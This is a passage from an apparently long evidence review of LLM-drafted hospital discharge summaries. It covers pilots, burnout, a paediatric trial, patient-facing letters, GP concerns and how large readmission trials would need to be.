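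The harm ratings apply to the drafts before editing. The pilot's published outcomes do not include a count of the errors that remained in the 219 summaries that went out, so they give only indirect evidence of what editing does. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the researchers' view that the omissions were "identifiable during physician review", but the table can include only omissions that a doctor found.

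The single-arm Stanford pilot cannot test non-inferiority either, because it had no clinician-written summaries to score alongside the edited drafts. The researchers could have had blinded reviewers rate the edited drafts mixed with clinician-written summaries from the months before the pilot. The patients in the two periods would still have differed, but the researchers would have had a comparison. The 57% rate of use can't replace that comparison, because doctors may use a draft for its convenience. The same caution applies to *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), which describes a live pilot with residents and physician assistants at a Dutch academic hospital.

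### Time saved and time felt

More than 65% of the Stanford hospitalists thought that the drafts saved them time, and nearly a third estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary. The savings recorded in the EHR's logs were much smaller. Among the seven doctors with data from before the pilot, median time fell for five and rose for two, by up to 1.5 minutes. The largest fall was 2.9 minutes, from 10.7 to 7.8, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). TechTarget mistakenly reports it as the average.

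A doctor who used to spend 10.7 minutes on a summary can't have saved 15 minutes on it. Some of the difference may be real, though, because the logs recorded only time spent in the discharge summary and may have missed time a hospitalist saved by reading the draft instead of searching through a week of notes. April Liang, one of the researchers, found the drafts most useful for complicated patients she had met shortly before they went home. One draft saved her little time but improved the summary by reminding her to tell the patient's primary care team about anaemia, which she had not been fully aware of.

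Studies without a concurrent comparison group report larger time savings. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, therapists at a Japanese hospital took a median of 23 minutes per summary before the tool was introduced and 10 minutes afterwards. The study covers only 38 summaries, and just nine of the 21 therapists contributed to both periods. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* adds that 9 of the 11 summaries in a safety check contained at least one error that a therapist had to verify. The 13-minute saving would matter less if a careful check took several of those minutes.

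### Workload and burnout

Burnout among the Stanford hospitalists improved. Ten of the 11 doctors answered surveys before and after the pilot, and their average score for work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 1.75 to 1.20 (p = 0.03), though it rose for two of them. The ten doctors' average rating of mental workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 57.5 to 52.3, but the change was not significant (p = 0.3), and three reported a heavier load.

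The researchers suggest that the drafts reduce mental effort rather than save time, because revising a text is less tiring than starting one. This fits the hospitalists' belief that they were working faster, but ten people with no control group provide only weak evidence for it. The ward may have been quieter during those weeks, or the doctors may have enjoyed trying something new, and either would lower the score even if the drafts had no effect.

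Evidence from AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, points the same way. *The augmented physician* cites a study of 263 physicians in which the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. That study also compared the same doctors before and after. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) reports that two scribes, compared with usual documentation, brought some improvement in burnout and had mixed effects on time, but still made clinically significant mistakes. A modest benefit for doctors therefore seems likely, though epocrates reports the Stanford researchers' warning that the gain could disappear if managers respond by giving each doctor more patients.

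Burnout is a reasonable outcome to measure, because less exhausted doctors may take better care of their patients. But it doesn't show how good the summaries are, since a doctor who had stopped checking drafts would probably feel less burdened too.

### Months of use and junior doctors

Stanford's ten-week pilot was too short to show whether doctors check drafts less carefully over time. The 11 hospitalists used 219 drafts, or about two a week each. If 2% of drafts contain a hallucination, each doctor would use a draft with one about every 25 weeks. Checking for errors that rare is dull, and doctors who have approved 49 sound drafts in a row have good reason to trust the next one. Better models will make the errors rarer still. MedAgentBrief stayed in routine use for another six months, until Stanford turned it off in April 2026 ahead of a similar tool from its EHR supplier, but the published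 error ratings cover only the pilot.

Subramanian and Rosner want studies that follow doctors over time at several hospitals. They worry about overreliance, complacent reviewing and "deskilling", the loss of an ability through lack of practice. They also ask whether doctors will begin to write like the tool and copy its errors. If that happened, the clinician-written summaries used as a baseline would get worse, and later models could match them more easily.

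Junior doctors have the most to lose from editing drafts, because they write many of the summaries and are still learning how. To write a hospital course, a resident has to work out why the team made each decision and which problems remain open. Editing a finished account may teach less of this, although residents might also learn from reading many good drafts. None of these studies measured the effect on learning. The Stanford ward had no residents, and the residents in the NYU study worked on patients they had never met. The Kyoto study compared how much time the drafts saved junior residents and other doctors, but with only 17 doctors it could have detected only a very large difference.

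NYU plans a randomised trial in which some clinicians get the tool and others don't, with note quality and charting time as outcomes. To measure whether clinicians lose skill by using the tool, researchers would have to run such a trial for many months and then take the tool away. Both groups could then write summaries unaided and check a set of drafts with planted errors, including omissions. If the residents who had used drafts missed more of the errors, the hospital would know that using the tool was weakening the review meant to catch its mistakes.

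## What happens after discharge: patients, general practitioners and readmissions

A discharge summary helps a patient only if somebody acts on it correctly. For example, the GP has to order the repeat blood test, and the patient has to know which tablets to stop taking. Almost none of the studies comparing LLM drafts with clinicians' summaries measure these actions, because their raters judge only the text, often years after the patient went home.

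### The outcomes a summary could affect

| Outcome | A possible measure | What comparisons of LLM and clinicians' summaries have measured |
|---|---|---|
| The next clinician's understanding | GPs answer questions about the patient after reading the summary | Ratings of the text only |
| Correct medication | The GP's medication list matches the hospital's two weeks later | Nothing |
| Completed follow-up | Requested tests and appointments take place on time | Nothing |
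| Timely delivery | Hours from discharge until the GP has the summary | Time to close the chart, before and after one pilot |
| The patient's understanding | The patient or family can explain the diagnosis and the plan | One randomised trial, in a children's emergency department |
| Readmission | Return to hospital within 30 days | Nothing |
| Death | Death within 30 days | Nothing |

Other studies may exist, but no published comparison appears to have followed patients as far as the last two rows.

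*MedAgentBrief* reports that, in the Stanford ward pilot, the median time to close a patient's chart didn't change significantly for six of the seven doctors with earlier data, and rose by 4.3 days for the seventh. One doctor's delay could have many causes. But the drafts arrived every morning, so if writing had been the main cause of late summaries, the charts should have closed sooner.

### The paediatric emergency trial

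The only randomised trial with real families appeared as a medRxiv preprint in October 2026, and Yesil gives its main results. The researchers randomised 153 children going home from a paediatric emergency department. Doctors assembled the discharge documents for one group from standard templates, and for the other group they checked drafts written by an open-weight model, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. The primary outcome was how closely the family's understanding at follow-up matched the child's record.

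The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with LLM-assisted ones. Yesil reports that comprehension "did not change". The difference in comprehension was −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.10. Yesil doesn't explain the scale, but the figures suggest a score from 0 to 1, which would make the difference one percentage point.

The interval doesn't exclude a meaningful loss. If the difference is the drafts' score minus the templates', families who received the drafts could have scored up to 12 points lower on comprehension. That is about one more wrong answer per family on the eight-question test, and it might be the question about when to bring the child back. The drafts would have met a non-inferiority margin of 15 points but not one of 10. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 30 points. With that spread, and if the drafts were as good as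 the templates, a trial would need about 145 families per group to have an 80% chance of meeting a 10-point margin, and about 580 per group for a 5-point margin.

The missing children add uncertainty that the interval doesn't include. The analysis left out 36 of the 153 children (24%), and Yesil doesn't report why or how many came from each group. Even if both groups lost the same number, the missing families may have differed between the groups. If understanding was 20 points lower among the missing families in the draft group than among those in the template group, the true difference would be about −5 points instead of −1. Families who are hard to reach by phone may also be the ones who struggle most with written instructions.

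Families had presumably also talked to a doctor or nurse before they left. A good conversation can make up for a poor document, so the trial was less able to detect a worse document. The difference could be larger in hospitals where staff explain less.

Reviewers also checked the final records that doctors would read, and found no discrepancies they rated as seriously consequential in any of the 117. Of those records, 58 started as LLM drafts and 59 were conventional. By the rule of three, finding no serious discrepancies in a group of either size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so the trial can't show that the two methods are equally safe. Most children who go straight home from an emergency department are also at low risk, so the result is weak evidence about safety for a 76-year-old with kidney injury and a long medication list.

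Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. The most useful finding is that they caught 18 of 22 unsupported additions but only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide (roughly 60% to 95% for the additions and 11% to 50% for the abbreviations), but they don't overlap.

A doctor checking a draft summary can probably miss a wrongly expanded abbreviation easily because they already know what it meant. Suppose a child's note contains "OM", meaning otitis media (an ear infection), and the draft expands it to osteomyelitis (a bone infection). The doctor who saw the child's ear may not notice the error, and the family or GP has no reason to doubt the diagnosis. Asking a model to write abbreviations in full, as in the London prompt, makes a summary easier for patients to read but also makes this error possible.

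After editing, the final records still contained 4 unsupported additions and 16 wrong expansions. Nobody judged any of these 20 errors seriously consequential, but a similar error rate in a hospital's drug names or diagnoses could do much more harm.

### Summaries written for patients

The paediatric trial tested understanding because families read the document. But according to *The quality and safety of using generative AI to produce patient-centred discharge*, most of the information in discharge summaries is for the primary care physician, and only a third of summaries contain information aimed at patients. After they go home, more than half of patients misunderstand what a medicine is for, how much to take or how often to take it.

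Some researchers therefore use models to write a second document in plain language, which needs a different test. A GP needs a complete summary and can cope with technical terms, while a patient needs one they can follow, even if it leaves out most of the hospital course. Since ordinary summaries serve patients so poorly, a plain-language version should be clearly better than them, not merely non-inferior.

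The evidence on understanding is encouraging. In a study by Kumar and colleagues, as summarised by the medical news service 2 Minute Medicine, GPT-4 rewrote discharge notes for four common conditions, including pneumonia and stroke. Each participant read two original notes and two rewritten ones. Scores on four multiple-choice questions were 1.2 points higher with the rewritten notes (95% interval 1.09 to 1.26). If each question was worth a point, that is more than one extra correct answer out of four.

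Only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished the study, and those who dropped out were more often Black or without a bachelor's degree. Among those who finished, the gains were largest for Black and Hispanic participants and for people with less health knowledge, so the study lost many of the people who might have benefited most. Participants also read standard notes chosen by the researchers, and somebody who has just left hospital, tired and worried, may take in less.

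*AI patient letters improve discharge understanding* describes a 2026 study by Holderried and colleagues in which GPT-4's letters improved patients' understanding. However, patients still often missed important information about preventing complications and managing their illness, which they need most once they are at home. NYU Langone Health has completed a small randomised trial, registered as *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries*, in which 61 medical inpatients received either GPT-4's instructions or the standard ones. With about 30 patients per group, the trial could detect only a large difference.

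Testing on simulated patients is cheaper than testing on real ones but gives much weaker evidence about people. *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had 18 models explain discharge plans to another model, which played the patient and then took a multiple-choice exam. Larger models did not always teach better. The results may help developers choose a model, but they may not apply to real patients, who can forget what they were told or ask a relative.

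A plain-language version made from the finished summary will omit anything the summary omits. If the summary for Mrs Hale, the invented patient with pneumonia, doesn't mention that her doctors stopped ramipril, her own copy won't mention it either, however clearly it is written.

Doctors, rather than patients, sometimes judge how clear a summary is for patients. *Study* (Spangler, 2026), a Newsday article, describes research at Stony Brook University in New York that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write summaries for 60 past cases with longer hospital stays. Physician reviewers preferred the model's summaries 95% of the time and found them easier to understand, to explain to patients and families, and to use for follow-up care. No patient took part. The documents were ordinary discharge summaries for the next clinical team, although the headline calls them "care plans".

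The Stony Brook study is more relevant to the comparison with clinicians. On long stays, which many earlier studies left out, the model made fewer clinically relevant omissions than the doctors. The San Francisco study found the opposite. The results may differ because the Stony Brook model was newer or because the doctors there wrote less detailed summaries. The reviewers found no significant difference in the potential harm from the two kinds of summary. Sixty cases are too few to show that the potential harm was equal, but the result shows that a near-unanimous preference for one kind of summary need not come with a measurable gain in safety.

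### The view of the doctor who receives the summary

In several studies, GPs and nursing-facility doctors often liked the drafts. These doctors know what they need from a summary, but they can't tell what is missing if they haven't seen the record.

Chelsea and Westminster Hospitals in London have used an LLM tool to draft discharge summaries since August 2025, and the NHS plans to offer it nationally, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). Victoria Tzortziou Brown, who chairs the Royal College of GPs, wants an independent evaluation showing that any such tool is "at least as safe and effective" as the current process, a non-inferiority claim about safety. She also wants tests in high-pressure settings and the findings published in full.

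An advisory group for the NHS data platform that would carry the tool warned that clinically relevant information could be lost, and asked whether regulators had classed the tool as a medical device. The platform's team answered that the tool supports clinical judgement and has several validation steps. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, has received assurances that a person will sign off every summary, but remains concerned about the speed of the rollout. In the paediatric trial, doctors signed off records with 16 wrongly expanded abbreviations, which supports that concern.

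Checking what GPs do after reading a summary would be a stronger test than asking for their opinion of it, which is what the Imperial team plans to do. Researchers could give each GP one version of Mrs Hale's summary and ask which medicines she should take next month and which test she needs. GPs who read the version that omits the decision about ramipril would probably renew her prescription for it. That version might still score well in a satisfaction survey because it is short and clear.

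Under this test, the doctor would also get credit for true but unrecorded facts, such as the phone call from Mrs Hale's daughter, if they led GPs to better decisions.

### Whether better summaries improve outcomes

There is little evidence that better summaries lead to better care, though it seems obvious that they should. The most direct test predates LLMs. *Patient readmissions, emergency visits, and adverse events after software‐assisted discharge from hospital* (2009) reports a trial at a teaching hospital in Illinois that randomised 70 hospital doctors to use either discharge software or the usual handwritten forms. Their 631 patients were all at high risk of readmission.

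The software had required fields and prompted doctors to enter pending tests. It produced a letter to the patient's own doctor, legible prescriptions with a note of changes for the pharmacist, instructions for the patient and a discharge order. These features cover many of the items that auditors find missing from ordinary summaries.

| Outcome | Software | Handwritten | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
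|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 6 months | 37.0% | 37.8% | −7.4 to +6.5 |
| Emergency visit within 6 months | 35.4% | 40.6% | −11.5 to +1.1 |
| Adverse event within 1 month | 7.3% | 7.3% | −3.7 to +4.3 |

The trial found no effect on any of the three outcomes. But its designers had planned to detect a 13-point fall in readmissions, or about a third of them, which a document is unlikely to achieve. The interval includes a fall of 7 points, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. The software also didn't speed up communication, which may limit the benefit of a clearer letter. Patients' own doctors reported hearing from the hospital within a week for 56.0% of the software group and 57.1% of the others.

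Observational studies disagree on whether better discharge summaries are linked to fewer readmissions. The case-control study *Hospital discharge documentation and risk of rehospitalisation* (Hansen, Strater and Smith, 2011) compared patients who were readmitted with patients who weren't. It found that completing the summary, or writing a good one, did not lower the risk of readmission. *Hospital discharge documentation of a designated clinician for follow-up care* studied stroke and hip fracture patients who moved to sub-acute care. Nearly 20% of the patients had summaries that named no clinician or clinic responsible for follow-up, and these patients were 60% more likely to be readmitted or die within 30 days.

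Neither study can separate the effect of the summary from the effects of whatever shaped it. A patient who leaves in a hurry on a Friday evening may get both a thin summary and a poorly prepared discharge, and may return only because of the second, which would make summaries look more important than they are. A careful doctor may write more for a very ill patient, who is likely to return anyway, which would hide a real benefit. Langelaan, Baines and colleagues (2017) expected letters to vary with the patient and the admission, and included unplanned readmission among the characteristics they examined in *Association of admission and patient characteristics with quality of discharge letters*.

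The figure for stroke and hip fracture gives a rough upper limit on the benefit of naming a responsible clinician in every summary. If the whole association were causal, doing so would prevent about one in ten of these readmissions and deaths. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

Quality ratings can only partly substitute for patient outcomes. They are most believable for information that somebody has to act on, such as a medication change or a pending test result, because leaving it out can lead directly to harm. Scores for tone or cohesion have no such direct link. Even for important information, ratings can't show how much harm an omission causes, because a GP may phone the ward for the missing details or the patient may remember them.

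### How large a readmission trial would have to be

Readmission matters to patients, and hospitals already record it, which makes it tempting as the main outcome of a trial. If 15% of patients return within 30 days whichever kind of summary they get, and the margin is 2 percentage points, the sample-size formula for a yes-or-no outcome gives:

n = 7.85 × [(0.15 × 0.85) + (0.15 × 0.85)] ÷ 0.02² ≈ 5,000 patients per arm

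This sample size assumes 80% power and a one-sided 2.5% test. At a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year, the trial would take about six months if every patient enrolled. A 1-point margin would need 20,000 patients per arm.

The calculation assumes that each patient's result is independent of the others. It is often better to randomise doctors, wards or whole hospitals, a design called cluster randomisation, because a doctor who uses drafts on Monday may write differently without one on Tuesday. But patients of the same doctor or ward tend to have similar results, so each extra patient in a cluster adds less information than a new patient elsewhere. The number of patients has to rise by a factor called the design effect:

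design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per cluster, and ρ, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. A value of 0.01 looks negligible but has a large effect when clusters are big:

| Patients per cluster | Design effect | Patients per arm | Clusters per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.08 | 5,400 | 600 |
| 50 | 1.49 | 7,500 | 150 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 10,000 | 100 |
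| 500 | 5.99 | 30,000 | 60 |

With ρ at 0.01, no trial with 50 or fewer clusters per arm could reach 80% power, however many patients it included. A single hospital would probably have too few wards, so the trial would need many hospitals or many doctors. The Illinois researchers had no estimate of ρ when they planned their trial, so they tried low, medium and high values. They had hoped for 25 patients per doctor but couldn't get that many, so they settled for 35 doctors per arm with nine patients each.

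A trial of this size is possible. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes one in Kenya that randomised 103 clinicians to work with or without an LLM assistant and enrolled 9,691 patients in under three months. The trial tested advice during consultations, not discharge summaries. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM arm and 2.0% in the other arm, and the adjusted difference was not significant.

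A 2-point margin may also be too wide. Suppose a good clinician-written summary prevents one in ten of the readmissions that would happen with no summary. Without summaries, the rate would then be 16.7% instead of 15%, a difference of 1.7 points, so a hospital that sent GPs nothing would pass a large enough trial with that margin. A margin of half the benefit, as in the FDA's clot-drug example, would be about 0.8 points and require roughly 29,000 patients per arm, before allowing for clusters.

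A trial that measures readmissions can also miss real harm. For example, a model might omit a needed follow-up test in 8% of summaries, and clinicians in 3%. If GPs fail to do half of the omitted tests, and one missed test in 20 leads to a readmission, the model would cause about 25 extra readmissions a year at a hospital with 20,000 discharges. A trial would need more than a million patients per arm to have a good chance of detecting that increase. Reviewers checking the summaries for missing tests could detect the difference in omissions with about 320 per arm.

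Completed follow-up is a sensible compromise between the two. It is an outcome for real patients, and an omission from the summary affects it directly. If 70% of the tests that patients need take place on time, a trial with a 5-point margin needs about 1,300 patients per arm, a quarter of the number needed for readmission. The researchers would have to list the needed tests from the patient record, because a list taken from the summary would leave out any tests the summary omitted.

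### Trials planned and abandoned

One team planned to look at patient outcomes. Mayo Clinic's registry entry, *Effect of Large Language Model in Assisting Discharge Summary Notes Writing*, describes a pilot for a cluster-randomised trial of an LLM tool called CURE. The full trial would have tested whether the tool improves care delivery "without adversely impacting patient outcomes". The pilot, on three cardiology services in Minnesota, was meant only to show that the researchers could recruit one patient a day. An earlier version of the entry lists a target of 1,015 patients. The clinic has since withdrawn the pilot with no participants, and the registry gives no reason.

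The most relevant upcoming trial is Pavol Jozef Safarik University's *The Accuracy and Efficacy of Large Language Model Written Hospital Course Summaries* (CLEAN) in Slovakia, which has not started enrolling. It will randomise 786 consecutive discharges to a hospital course that a model drafts and the treating physician edits, or to one that a physician writes without a model. A committee that doesn't know which method produced each text will judge whether it contains all the important information and nothing incorrect or invented. The margin is 5 percentage points.

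CLEAN avoids several weaknesses of earlier studies. It sets its margin in advance, tests edited text as the main question and unedited drafts as a secondary one, and includes every adult discharge, even when the patient died in hospital. The model will work from the complete notes in routine care. But the listed outcomes concern the text and the doctors' time, and none measures what happens to patients after they leave hospital.

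The trial may also be too small. With 393 discharges per arm and a 5-point margin, it has the usual 80% power to show non-inferiority only if about 93% of the summaries in both arms are free of important omissions and errors. That share may be too high to expect, since physicians in San Francisco averaged 1.82 errors per narrative, although the Slovak committee may overlook small omissions. If only half the summaries in each arm pass, the trial will have about a 29% chance of showing non-inferiority, even if the edited drafts are exactly as good. The most likely result would then be inconclusive, which would not mean that the drafts are unsafe.
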